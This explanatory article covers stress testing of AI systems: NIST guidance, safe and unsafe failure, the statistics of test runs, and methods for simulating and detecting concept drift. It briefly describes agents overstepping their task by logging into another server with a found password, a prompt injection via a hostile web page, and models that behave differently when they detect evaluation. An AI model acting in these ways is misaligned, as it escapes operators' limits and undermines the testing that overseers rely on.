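# Stress tests for AI systems: concept drift, high load and the replay of past failures

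## What is being tested, and what it means to fail safely

A stress test runs an AI system under conditions harsher than, or different from, those its developers designed it for. Testers might darken the photographs that an image classifier has to label, send a chatbot ten times its usual traffic, return an error whenever a software agent looks up a record, or run a driverless car's software through a reconstruction of a crash. They then measure how far performance falls and record what the system does when it can no longer do its job. Engineers have long tested bridges and jet engines this way, and regulators test banks. There are two more reasons to test AI systems, both described in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The data they depend on can change over time, sometimes sharply and without warning, and the systems and their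 surroundings are complex enough that failures are hard to detect and respond to.

Any system fails under enough stress, so a tester wants to know how it fails as well as when. A system fails safely if it stops, declines, hands over control or offers a reduced service without causing serious harm. It fails unsafely if it carries on with a harmful or wrong action, or loses a protection without anyone noticing.

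### Models, agents and operating limits

An AI model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer has tuned to fit a body of data. An image classifier turns the brightness values of a photograph into a label, for example, and a language model produces text in response to text. People nearly always use a model as part of an AI system, which also includes software, computers, data feeds and often human staff. NIST's definition of an AI system covers machine-based systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment. A test of the model alone can miss failures elsewhere in the system, such as an overflowing queue or a database that returns last week's prices.

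*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance from NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, defines AI agents as systems that interact with an environment, receive information and carry out actions on their own towards a specified goal. A typical agent combines at least one generative model with "scaffolding", software that gives the model tools such as a web browser or a command line. The three agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, for what most people call AI because President Trump told federal agencies to change the term in an executive order of September 2026, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The new term does not imply a more capable kind of system.

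A system's operating limits are the range of conditions in which tests or experience have shown that it works acceptably. For example, suppose a bank has a phone app that reads photographed cheques and has tested it only in well-lit rooms. Dim light is then outside the app's operating limits, even if the app would work there. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) uses a similar term, "knowledge limits", and recommends that organisations document these limits and how far a system's performance generalises beyond the conditions in which it was developed.

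Conditions can also change while the system stays the same. When customers buy phones with different cameras, the photographs that reach the cheque reader change. This is feature drift, a change over time in the distribution of the inputs alone, P(X). Concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the correct answer, P(Y|X). It affects a fraud detector when criminals adopt a pattern of payments that used to be innocent, because the same input now has a different correct answer.

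### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Both are useful for designing stress tests because they supply conditions known to occur.

Official definitions of an AI incident vary. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a meeting notice, counts cyberattacks on AI systems as incidents, along with harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST, NSA and CISA define a narrower event for agents, the "control incident". An agent causes one when it takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise either the limits its operator has set on the task or the operator's means of oversight. A "control near miss" falls short of a control incident but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

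The definitions classify some cases differently. If an agent assigned to tidy files on one server finds a password and logs in to a second server without doing any damage, that is a near miss under the harm-based definition. It may already be a control incident under the agencies' definition, which does not require any effect on an outside party. If an agent reads a hostile web page and follows hidden instructions to send money to a criminal, that is an incident under the harm-based definition. But the agencies treat an action that follows an attacker's instructions as "instructed", so they do not count it as the primary cause of a control incident. A team that builds its tests only from a log of control incidents would therefore have no reason to include the hostile web page.

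### Four forms of safe failure

The simplest way to fail safely is to decline the task. If a cheque-reading app cannot make out a handwritten amount, it rejects the photograph and asks for another, which delays the customer by a minute. A system can also hand the task to someone else, as when a shop's chatbot receives a refund claim that its rules do not cover and passes the conversation to a member of staff. A navigation app that loses its live traffic feed can offer a reduced service, with directions from a stored map and a notice that journey times no longer reflect the traffic. A robot lawnmower stops its blade when somebody lifts it off the grass.

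The fallback is whatever takes over when the main system is unreliable. It may be a simpler model, an older version, a fixed rule, a person or a stop.

Whether any of these responses is safe depends on the circumstances. A stationary lawnmower is harmless, but a driverless car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going. A handover works only if somebody is free to take over and has the information to do so. If a person describes symptoms of a heart attack to a chatbot, simply refusing to discuss medicine could do harm. A safe refusal would at least direct the person to an ambulance. If a navigation app loses its traffic feed without telling the driver, the driver won't know that its routes no longer take current traffic into account.

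To fail safely, a system must also detect when its output may be wrong. Many systems attach a confidence score to each output, and the developers set a cut-off below which the fallback takes over. With a cut-off of 0.9, the cheque reader's app might accept a reading of "£100" with a score of 0.97 and reject "£700" with a score of 0.55. But the stress that causes a misreading can also make the score unreliable. If the system reads a dark photograph of a £100 cheque as "£700" with a score of 0.95, the app accepts the reading and the bank credits the wrong amount. A developer who has checked the cut-off only on clear photographs cannot tell how often this will happen on dark ones.

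The other kind of unsafe failure is harder to notice. For example, a messaging service might run each message through a filter for threats and abuse. If heavy traffic makes the filter too slow to reply, the software might deliver messages without waiting for it. Users notice no fault, and most of the messages are harmless, but the filter no longer protects users from threats and abuse.

### NIST's suggestions under Measure 2.6

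NIST divides its framework into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), each with numbered outcomes. To meet Measure 2.6, which covers safety, an organisation shows that its system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that the system can "fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". A companion document, the AI RMF Playbook, suggests ways to reach each outcome.

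NIST's *Measure*, the part of the Playbook on measurement, suggests that developers begin with test data and simulations, move to tests in live use only afterwards, and track several measures of quality and error. They should stress-test the system under likely scenarios, such as concept drift and high load, and also beyond its known limitations. NIST advises them to consult experts in the field of use, who for a cheque reader would include the bank's fraud staff. They should also test under conditions similar to those of past incidents and near misses, and use chaos engineering, which means deliberately breaking parts of a system to see how the rest responds. They should document the range of conditions in which they have tested the system and shown that it fails safely.

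That record is also useful after the first release. NIST suggests that developers try to widen the range over time by modifying the system in response to tests and events in live use. The same page covers resilience separately, under Measure 2.7, where one mark of a resilient system is that it can "degrade safely and gracefully" when it has to.

NIST's Measure 2.6 does not specify a level of stress, a number of runs or an acceptable rate of failure, and each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk. This is understandable in guidance that covers uses as different as lawnmowers and hospitals, but it means two companies can follow the suggestions and produce evidence of very different strength.

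The guidance is also voluntary. NIST describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps" for organisations to follow in full, and invites them to use as many or as few of its suggestions as suit them. Any legal duty a developer has to test comes from a statute or a regulator.

NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework*. It released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, according to the framework's web page. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST describes the new version as in progress and will update the Playbook after revising the framework, so the existing text of Measure 2.6 is still current. None of the subjects to be removed concerns stress testing, although the revision could go further than the instruction. The most recent related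 step is a concept note of April 2026 for a version of the framework aimed at operators of critical infrastructure, which is meant to point them to more specific practices.

### How developers specify a test

A usable test needs a written plan. For the cheque reader, for example, the stress is dim light, and the levels are 500 lux (about the light of an office), 100, 50, 20 and 10 lux (closer to a street at night). The 500-lux level adds no stress. It is there for comparison, because any mistakes the reader makes at that level are not caused by dim light.

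The next step is to define the expected behaviour at each level. The bank might expect the app to read nearly every cheque at 100 lux and above. Below that, the bank might accept any number of rejected photographs as long as the app does not credit a wrong amount. The threshold expresses these expectations in numbers, such as at least 95% of cheques read correctly at 100 lux and above, and wrong credits on fewer than 1% of photographs at every level. The test can then also locate the breaking point, the smallest amount of stress at which performance falls below the threshold.

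The last part of the plan is a stopping rule, which sets when testing ends. Here the testers could photograph 300 different cheques at each level, and fail a level as soon as the app credits one wrong amount. If they tested on live accounts, they would need another rule to protect customers, such as switching the app off after the first error that affects someone's balance.

Testers should write all this down before the first run. Otherwise they can move the threshold to fit the results, or keep testing until the results look good. If a reader credits the wrong amount on 1% of photographs and the testers restart their count after every error, they will need about 1,900 photographs on average to get 300 correct in a row, which they can then report as a clean series.

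### Works, fails safely, fails unsafely

After each run, the testers sort the result into one of three groups. The system works if it does the task correctly with its protections in place. It fails safely if it does not complete the task but declines, hands the task over, reduces its service or stops, and nobody is seriously harmed. Any other result is an unsafe failure.

Accuracy, the share of cases a system gets right, merges the second and third groups. Suppose a bank compares three cheque readers on the same 1,000 dim photographs, and each rejected photograph costs £2 in staff time while each wrong credit costs £200 to put right.

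| Reader | Works | Fails safely | Fails unsafely | Accuracy | Cost of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 95 | 5 | 90% | £1,190 |
| B | 900 | 10 | 90 | 90% | £18,020 |
| C | 940 | 0 | 60 | 94% | £12,000 |

Readers A and B have the same accuracy, but B credits the wrong amount 18 times as often. A bank that chose by accuracy would buy C, even though C's failures cost ten times as much as A's.

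One remedy is to compute accuracy only over the photographs for which the app gave an amount. Reader A then scores 99.4%, C 94% and B 90.9%, which is the right order. But a reader could score very high on this measure by rejecting all but the easiest photographs, and one that rejected every photograph would never fail unsafely. The bank's plan therefore has two thresholds, one for how often the app has to work and another for how often it may fail unsafely.

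Averages across conditions cause a similar problem. If all five of reader A's wrong credits came from the 100 darkest photographs, its unsafe failure rate is 5% in that light and zero elsewhere, and the overall figure of 0.5% does not describe either condition. Under Measure 1.3, NIST recommends measurements that go beyond averages over test cases and focus on pockets of failure with potentially serious consequences.

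Some runs are hard to classify. If the messaging service skips its filter, the run is an unsafe failure even when the message turns out to be a birthday greeting, because a threat would have gone through in the same way. The same run would count as a success in an accuracy score. A handover is hard to judge until the fallback has finished, since a refund claim that the chatbot passes to staff may sit unread in their inbox for a month. To classify such cases, testers need a record of the whole system, including the state of its protections and what happened after the model produced its output.

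### What a clean result proves

The app could process all 300 photographs at one light level without an unsafe failure and still have a true unsafe failure rate above zero. If that rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of no unsafe failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. An app that fails unsafely on 1% of photographs would therefore pass this test with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%.

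If n runs produce no unsafe failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance, found by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the bound is about 3/n. It is 1% after 300 clean runs and 0.1% after 3,000. A developer who wants to claim fewer than one unsafe failure in a million runs needs about three million clean ones. The 95% means that, whatever the true rate, a bound calculated this way will fall below it no more than about 5% of the time.

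A bound of 1% may not be good enough. If customers send 10,000 photographs a day in dim light, a 1% failure rate would mean 100 wrong credits a day. One unsafe failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, so 300 photographs are no longer enough to show that the rate is below 1%. This is why, under the bank's plan, a level fails at the first wrong credit.

The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. If the testers spread 300 photographs evenly over five light levels, they have 60 at each, and a test with no failures gives a bound of 5% for any one level. The 1% bound holds only for an equal mixture of all five levels, which no real group of customers is likely to match.

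The runs also have to be independent, and testers of language models and agents can easily mislead themselves about this. Such systems often respond differently to the same input. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report on AI systems after release, note that the differences can be subtle or vast, so running one scenario many times is worthwhile. But 300 clean runs of one refund request show only that the agent rarely mishandles that request, not how it would handle a request in another language or one for an order that the shop has lost.

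Repeating a small set of scenarios can miss failures that a larger set would reveal. Suppose testers write 20 scenarios and run each 15 times, for 300 runs in all. Suppose also that the agent always fails unsafely in one tenth of the scenarios it could meet, and never in the rest. The chance that 20 randomly chosen scenarios include none of the bad ones is 0.9^20, or about 12%. In that case, the testers would report 300 runs without an unsafe failure for an agent whose true failure rate is 10%. If they ran 300 different randomly chosen scenarios once each, the chance of missing every bad one would be practically zero.

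Survey statisticians roughly correct for clustered results by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly results within a scenario resemble each other. With 15 runs per scenario and ρ at 1, the 300 runs count as only 20 independent runs, and the bound is about 14%. With ρ at 0.5, they count as about 38, and the bound is about 8%. Testers seldom know ρ beforehand, so if they want to draw conclusions about scenarios in general, it is safer to spend the budget on new scenarios before repeating old ones. Similarly, if the developers fix a fault and rerun the same 300 cases, a clean result shows only that the fix works on those cases, which the developers could see when they wrote it.

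Even 300 different scenarios sample only what the testers thought to include, and the statistics cannot correct for what they left out. Rao and colleagues note that most tests before release take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. They add that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that such models behave differently in tests than in real use. If so, even a large and varied set of runs without failures would be weak evidence of how they behave in use. NIST recommends testing before deployment and regularly during operation.

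In the record that NIST suggests developers write, "fails safely in low light" would therefore be too vague to check or build on. A better entry would be: "At 20 lux, with 300 different cheques photographed once each on two models of phone, version 4 of the app credited no wrong amounts, so the rate of unsafe failure in these conditions is probably below 1%. Nobody has tested the app below 10 lux."

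## Simulating concept drift

Developers cannot collect future data, such as the cheques that customers will write in two years, so they have to simulate drift to test a system against it. They can alter data they already hold, alter a model of how the data arise, or take a shift that has appeared in live data and apply it to older records with known answers.

### Kinds of drift

The joint probability of an input X and its correct answer Y is P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X). Feature drift changes P(X), and concept drift changes P(Y|X). Suppose a bank's fraud detector lets through payments of more than £500 to new payees, because only 2% of them are fraudulent. If these payments grow from 5% to 15% of the total and 2% are still fraudulent, the bank has feature drift. It will lose more money, but letting the payments through is still the right rule. If they stay at 5% of the total but 60% are now fraudulent,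 the bank has concept drift. The inputs look the same as before, but the rule is now wrong. The bank finds out only when customers report the fraud, which may take weeks.

Many researchers use "concept drift" more loosely, for any change in P(X, Y). *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) uses this broader definition, and calls a change in P(Y|X) "real drift" and a change in P(X) "virtual drift". One of its examples of real drift is a new strain of an illness, which changes the probability of the disease given the same symptoms. An example of virtual drift is a weather model that learned from autumn data and starts to receive winter data. Virtual drift can still reduce accuracy, because the model has seen few inputs of the new kind. Real and virtual drift often occur together.

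Drift also varies in speed. Abrupt drift happens at a single moment, as when the Covid-19 pandemic changed how people shopped. In gradual drift the old and new patterns coexist while the new one becomes more common. When a scam spreads from city to city, for example, the same payment is innocent in one place and suspicious in another. In incremental drift the pattern itself moves through intermediate stages, as when inflation slowly raises the amount at which a payment becomes unusual. In recurring drift an old pattern returns, as holiday shopping does every December. If a developer retrains a model only on December's purchases, the model will be out of date again in January.

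### Altering a real data stream

The most direct method is to change real records from some point onwards. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) does this with seven streams of labelled records, including electricity prices, readings from chemical gas sensors and types of forest cover. Each stream contains between about 8,600 and 100,000 records.

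They first shuffled each stream so that any drift already in it would not affect the results. They then picked a random starting point between 50% and 80% of the way through and applied one of four changes to the records after it. For abrupt drift, they changed every later record. For gradual drift, they changed each record with a probability that rose linearly from 0 to 1 over the next 500 to 2,500 records, depending on the stream. They ran 50 trials for each stream and type of drift, with a new shuffle and starting point each time.

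| Change | What the testers do to later records | Do the inputs change? | Does the correct answer for a given input change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class prior | Drop some records of one class at random | Yes | Yes |
| Label swap | Give every record of one class the label of another | No | Yes |
| Feature permutation | Put the columns in a different order | Yes | Yes |
| Feature filtering | Drop records in which one feature is above its earlier median | Yes | No |

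Under the strict definition, feature filtering is feature drift, and only the label swap is concept drift with no change in the inputs. The class-prior change is less obviously concept drift, but it also changes the probability of fraud for a given input. If testers drop a fraction p of the fraudulent records, they multiply the odds of fraud by 1 − p for every input. With p at one half, a kind of payment that had a one in two chance of being fraudulent now has a one in three chance.

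Cerqueira and colleagues used the altered streams to compare 14 drift detectors, programs that raise an alarm when they find signs of drift. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases detected, and runs from 0 to 1. SEED was among the most consistent detectors. Under abrupt drift, it averaged 0.61 on feature permutation, 0.37 on label swaps, 0.30 on class-prior changes and 0.24 on feature filtering. ABCD(X), a detector that examined only the inputs, scored 0.98 on feature permutation and 0 on label swaps, which leave the inputs unchanged. A developer who simulated only permutation would have thought ABCD(X) nearly perfect. Most detectors had lower median scores under gradual drift than under abrupt drift.

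The paper warns that synthetic data and synthetic drifts "are often unrealistic", so it is unclear whether results from them hold elsewhere. The researchers therefore altered real records instead of generating records from a formula. Their appendix gives this concern some support. On three wholly artificial streams, nearly every detector did better under gradual drift than under abrupt drift, the opposite of the result on real records. On one of these streams, for instance, SEED scored 0.46 under abrupt drift and 0.63 under gradual drift. The detectors ranked broadly the same on real and artificial data, so artificial streams may be good enough for choosing a detector but poor for predicting how well it will do.

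Altered real records are also unrealistic in some respects. Shuffling removes seasons and trends, each trial has only one drift, and the changes are crude. The labels for diseases or types of fraud rarely swap overnight, and the closest practical equivalent of feature permutation is a software update that mixes up the columns of a table. The classifier in these trials received the correct answer immediately after each prediction and trained on it. A developer whose model will stay fixed for months should freeze it during the test, because otherwise the result combines the damage from the drift with the model's recovery.

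### Weakening one relationship in a causal model

A more plausible drift might change a single relationship between variables and leave everything else unchanged. To simulate that, a tester needs a model of how the variables influence one another. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) built one from a survey of mental health in technology workplaces. It covers 23 items, including age, family history, the employer's benefits and whether mental health interferes with the respondent's work. They tested a classifier, made of many small decision trees, that predicted whether a respondent had sought treatment.

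The researchers used a structural causal model, which combines a diagram of arrows from causes to effects with an equation for each variable. They drew the diagram with the PC algorithm, which uses tests of statistical independence to decide which variables are directly linked. They also added common-sense constraints that allowed no arrows into age, gender, self-employment or family history, and no arrows out of treatment. They then fitted an equation to each variable that had causes, using linear regression for numbers and logistic regression for categories, with random noise added. To generate an artificial respondent, the software draws values for the variables without causes, then follows the arrows to generate the rest.

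Before changing anything, the researchers checked the artificial respondents against the real ones in three ways:

- They compared how the variables vary together, using a standard measure of misfit called RMSEA. They had set a limit of 0.08, and the model scored 0.068.
- They compared the distribution of each variable separately and found no significant difference.
- They ran classifiers trained on real respondents on both groups. The tree classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, was 0.796 on each.

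They also ran the procedure on a small dataset with a known causal diagram, and it recovered that diagram exactly. These checks show that the model imitates the original survey, but they cannot show that it would respond correctly to a change, because many causal diagrams can produce nearly the same data.

The simulated drift changes the strength of a relationship, which is a coefficient β in one of the equations:

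β' = (1 + δ)β

Here δ is the size of the drift, so δ = −0.35 weakens the relationship by 35%. Suppose β is 2 in a logistic regression. A one-unit increase in the cause then multiplies the odds of the effect by e², or about 7.4. After a drift of −0.35, β' is 1.3 and the same increase multiplies the odds by only about 3.7.

Lafrance and colleagues imagined that employees would come to see professional treatment as inaccessible or useless. People whose mental health interfered with their work would still say so in the survey, but fewer of them would seek treatment. The researchers moved δ from 0 to −0.5 in 20 steps, generated new respondents at each step and measured the classifier's performance. The plot of performance against δ is the robustness curve. With M for performance and τ for the threshold, the breaking point is:

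δ_crit = the δ with the smallest |δ| for which M(δ) < τ

About half of the respondents had sought treatment, so random guessing would give a precision of 0.5. The threshold τ was set 40% higher, at 0.7. Precision began at just under 0.8 and fell by about 0.15 over the whole range of δ. On the smoothed curve, it dropped consistently below 0.7 at a δ of about −0.35.

That figure is approximate. In a run with 500 artificial respondents per step, precision first fell below the 0.7 threshold at −0.15, recovered at the next step, and was back above it, at 0.717, at −0.35. Taken literally, the formula would put this run's breaking point at −0.15. When the researchers required three consecutive steps below the threshold, the breaking point moved to about −0.28. They then repeated the simulation 50 times under the three-step rule and got a mean of −0.327, with a 95% interval from −0.444 to −0.206.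 They advise readers to treat the breaking point as an order of magnitude.

Much of this uncertainty could be avoided by generating more artificial respondents, which costs almost nothing. With 500 respondents per step, about half receive a positive prediction, so the precision at each step has a margin of error of between 5 and 6 percentage points. With 4,000 per step, the margin would be about 2 points.

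The researchers also weakened the links between treatment and four other items: family history, knowledge of care options, the employer's benefits, and resources for seeking help. None of these produced a breaking point, even at −0.5. The classifier's weakness is therefore its heavy dependence on one answer. A developer could watch that answer closely or train a classifier that relies on it less. Because the simulation changes only P(Y|X), a monitor that examines only the inputs cannot detect the drift.

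The method rests on strong assumptions. The survey must include every important common cause of any two variables, and the causal diagram cannot contain loops. Variables must be independent in the data exactly where the diagram implies they are, with no two effects cancelling out by coincidence. The method also assumes that the equations are linear, apart from the logistic step for categories. A single survey cannot prove which of two variables came first. Some of these assumptions may matter less than they seem to, because the researchers repeated the test with three other causal diagrams, one deliberately implausible, and found breaking points between −0.30 and −0.40.

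A breaking point also doesn't show how likely the drift is, so somebody who knows the field has to judge that. The classifier has a comfortable margin if attitudes to treatment hardly ever change by more than 10%, but none if they change by 50% in a recession.

### Reproducing a shift that has already appeared

Once a system is in use, its developers can see how the inputs have changed, but they often cannot see how much this has reduced the model's accuracy, because the correct answers arrive late. One way to estimate the effect is to reproduce the change on older records with known answers and run the model on them again. To do this properly, the developers need to know what caused the change.

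*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a music streaming service to illustrate the difficulty. A model predicts which subscribers will cancel ("churn"), partly from how much they listen. Recorded listening then falls sharply. Subscribers may really be listening less, or a table join may have failed, so the software could not match some subscribers to their listening records and entered zero instead. Both events produce the same fall in the data, but only the first makes people more likely to leave.

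Suppose that 100 of 1,000 subscribers are inactive, and that 60% of the inactive subscribers and 4% of the active ones will cancel, 96 people in total. If listening really falls, so that 550 subscribers are inactive, and the cancellation rates stay the same for each group, 348 will cancel. Now suppose nobody changes their habits, but the join fails for a random half of the subscribers. The data again show 550 people with zero activity, but still only 96 subscribers will cancel. The cancellation rate among the 550 is now about 14%, because most of them are active people with a missing record. For the model, this is concept drift, because the same recorded input now has a different correct answer, even though the subscribers haven't changed.

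Two common methods of estimating performance without new labels make opposite assumptions about such a shift. Importance weighting weights each old record by how common its inputs are now divided by how common they were before. In the example, inactive subscribers get a weight of 0.55/0.10 = 5.5 and active ones 0.45/0.90 = 0.5. This method assumes that P(Y|X) is unchanged, so it implies 348 cancellations in both cases. Optimal transport matches old records to new ones with the least total change in inputs and keeps the old outcomes. It assumes that the inputs changed but the outcomes did not, so it implies 96 cancellations in both cases.

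Leest and colleagues tested both methods on real subscription data. They simulated a change in behaviour by including more low-activity subscribers, and a join failure by setting activity to zero for a random half of the records. They compared the estimated F1 score of a churn model with its actual score. The table gives the mean absolute error over 30 draws, and the error from assuming that the score had not changed.

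| What happened | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changed | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true, but did worse than using no method when the assumption was false. When both events happened together, assuming no change gave the smallest error, probably because the two events happened to push the score in opposite directions.

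Developers can solve this problem by recording more about how the data were made. If the software logs which joins succeeded, they can look only at subscribers with a successful join. In the numerical example, 50 of those 500 people are inactive, the same 10% as before, so behaviour has not changed. The developers can then erase listening records from the old data at the current rate of failed joins, reweight the old data for any real change in the subscribers, and run the model on the result.

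This combined method generally had the lowest error across 15 datasets. On the churn data with missing values, its average error in F1 was 0.068, against 0.099 for importance weighting, 0.112 for assuming no change and 0.157 for optimal transport. On loan defaults with missing values, however, assuming no change gave a slightly smaller error in F1. The researchers introduced the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, gave the method information about which faults were present. Error grew when they withheld some of that information. A company with poor logs would have even less of it.

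### Testing on later data

Developers with dated records can test a model against real drift by training it on data up to some date and testing it on later data. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) did this with 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors taken between 1905 and 2013, using models that labelled the sex of the person in each portrait. Convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns in an image, were the most accurate on portraits from the period they had trained on, at about 93%, but averaged 79% on later years. The simplest network's accuracy fell less, from about 69% to 62%.

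The most accurate models lost the most, although they were still well ahead on average. The researchers think the details that best separated the classes, such as hairstyles, also changed the most. They found a similar pattern in product reviews but not in scientific abstracts, where most types of model lost about 3 points.

For language models, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, ran the same kind of test on web text. They trained a separate small model on each year's text, from 2013 onwards, and tested every model on every year. They measured loss, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. To allow for some years being harder to predict than others, they subtracted the loss of a model trained on the test year itself:

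ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Here s is the training year and t is the test year. This excess loss grew steadily with the gap between the years in all three collections of text. It grew faster when the test text was later than the training text, as it is for every model in use. The exact amounts would not carry over to commercial models, which are far larger and train on many years at once.

Some of the change came from how the data was gathered, as with the failed join, rather than from how people write. The sharpest shift was in 2017, when Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage. The number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two.

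Thomas and colleagues then measured how quickly test scores go out of date by running 19 versions of open language models on 12 sets of dated tasks, such as classifying patents and answering biomedical questions. The older a score was, the worse it predicted the model's score on the next period's material. Using only the latest year's score, instead of the average of all earlier years, cut the prediction error by about a third. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did worse on newer material when matching citations to scientific papers, but better when answering questions about the news. The news articles end in 2020, so that improvement doesn't show how the models handle events after their training. Developers should keep the dates on test data and report results by period, because a single average can hide a trend in either direction.

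The way testers write the questions also affects whether performance drops. *Test of Time* (2025) compares two sets of questions based on the same scientific papers, some published before the models' training data ended and some after. When the researchers removed words from the papers' sentences and asked models to fill them in, most models did worse on the later papers. The drop did not appear when a language model had turned the papers into multi-step problems. The suggested explanation is that rewriting makes a paper unrecognisable even to a model trained on it. If so, part of the drop on fill-in questions occurs because models remember sentences from the earlier papers, and a developer would be wrong to treat that part as a loss of general ability.

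Models of similar age can also respond very differently. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that check citations, includes 448 entries from 2024 and 2025 that are partly or wholly later than the models' training data. On these, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 59.5% of the genuine citations. This error rate changed about a tenth as much for two Claude models as for Qwen3-235B, although the Claude models' training data ended not much later. Newer models are not always steadier. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, FreshBench, on which newer models were more capable but often declined faster on questions about the future. In time-series forecasting, *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) reports that Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 consistently led tests on fixed data but ranked near the bottom of their group for stability on newly arriving data. Developers have to measure a model's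 resistance to drift because they cannot safely infer it from the model's release date or its score on old data.

### Simulated drift compared with real drift

The best check on a simulated drift would be to publish the prediction, wait for a real drift and compare the two. Cerqueira and colleagues and Lafrance and colleagues did not do this. Leest and colleagues came closer, because their subscription records contain real changes over time as well as the faults they added. They followed a churn model for twelve weeks, reproducing each week's observed changes on older records. On average their estimates were better than importance weighting, but they missed a sharp fall in the model's performance in week 8. The fall would have happened without the added faults, and it came as the cancellation rate nearly doubled in a week. The researchers did not establish the cause. Their method can reproduce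 only changes that show up in the variables they observe, and whatever made so many people cancel apparently did not show up clearly enough in those variables.

The closest comparison of simulated and real shifts comes from medical imaging, though it concerns differences between scanners and patients, not changes over time. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from one make of scanner. They used a generative model to redraw the X-rays as if another make had taken them, while keeping the patient's anatomy largely the same. For 18 combinations of classifier and scanner, they compared the predicted change in performance with the actual change on real X-rays from the other scanner.

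The correlation between the two was 0.93. Simple alterations, such as changing the image's contrast or sharpness, did much worse, reaching 0.30 at best. They tended to understate the harm and missed that performance improved in one direction, when classifiers trained on one make moved to the other. For classifiers trained on one sex and tested on the other, the correlation was 0.85, against about 0.47 for the best simple alteration. On mammograms it was 0.69, and the simulation underestimated some of the losses.

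The correlation of 0.93 probably overstates the method's accuracy a little. Performance fell when classifiers moved to one scanner and rose when they moved to the other, so a simulation that got both directions right would produce a high correlation even if it could not tell a robust classifier from a fragile one. Kendall's τ, which is based on ranks, was only 0.49 for the same data, though the best simple alteration reached only 0.13.

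A larger obstacle to using this result for drift is that the generative model was trained on images from both scanners. Training it required examples of the new conditions, though not information about which patients had pneumonia. A hospital that has bought a new scanner can collect such images in a few weeks. But there are no examples of a change that has not happened yet, so the tester has to guess what it will look like.

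Dated records can partly substitute for waiting. A developer with ten years of data could fit a causal model to the first seven, ask experts which relationships are likely to weaken and by how much, and draw the robustness curves. The developer could then use the last three years to check which of those relationships did weaken, and whether the classifier lost as much accuracy as the curves predicted. The experts would know what happened in those years, so hindsight could still influence their predictions, but they should at least make them before anyone looks at the later records.

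## Testing drift alarms and the response to them

When the data drift, an AI system can fail safely only if an alarm goes off and the response limits the harm. Either step can go wrong. A bank might not learn for months that its fraud detector is out of date, or it might learn within days but retrain the detector on faulty data. Developers can test the alarm and the response separately, then together in a drill.

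### The Drift Detection Method

The most direct kind of alarm monitors a model's error rate. Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced a simple one, the Drift Detection Method (DDM), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, in 2004. After each case, the software compares the model's answer with the correct one and updates p, the error rate over all n cases so far. It also calculates the standard deviation of that rate:

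s = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The software stores the values of p and s from when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It warns when p + s reaches p_min + 2·s_min and raises the alarm when p + s reaches p_min + 3·s_min. A new model then learns from the cases since the warning.

Suppose a model has made 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and p + s is at its lowest so far. Then p_min is 0.1, s_min is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000) ≈ 0.0095, and the alarm level is about 0.128. If the error rate then jumps to 30%, p + s will typically reach the warning level after about 50 more cases and the alarm level after about 104. If the error rate rises only to 12%, p moves towards 0.12 while s shrinks, so the sum stays below 0.128 and the alarm will probably never go off.

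After a longer run of 10,000 cases at a 10% error rate, DDM's alarm level is 0.109. It can now detect a rise to 12%, though only after about 4,800 more cases. But it needs about 308 cases to detect the jump to 30%, three times as many as after the shorter run, because the old cases dilute the new ones. Testers should therefore inject drift at several points in a model's life. For gradual drift, Khan and Sadaoui recommend a variant called EDDM, which measures the distance between errors but is more prone to false alarms.

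DDM can also raise a false alarm if a model happens to make few errors early on. A model with a true error rate of 10% has about a 3% chance of making exactly one error in its first 50 cases. If that happens, the alarm level is at most 7.9%, so the alarm is bound to go off as the measured error rate rises back to 10%.

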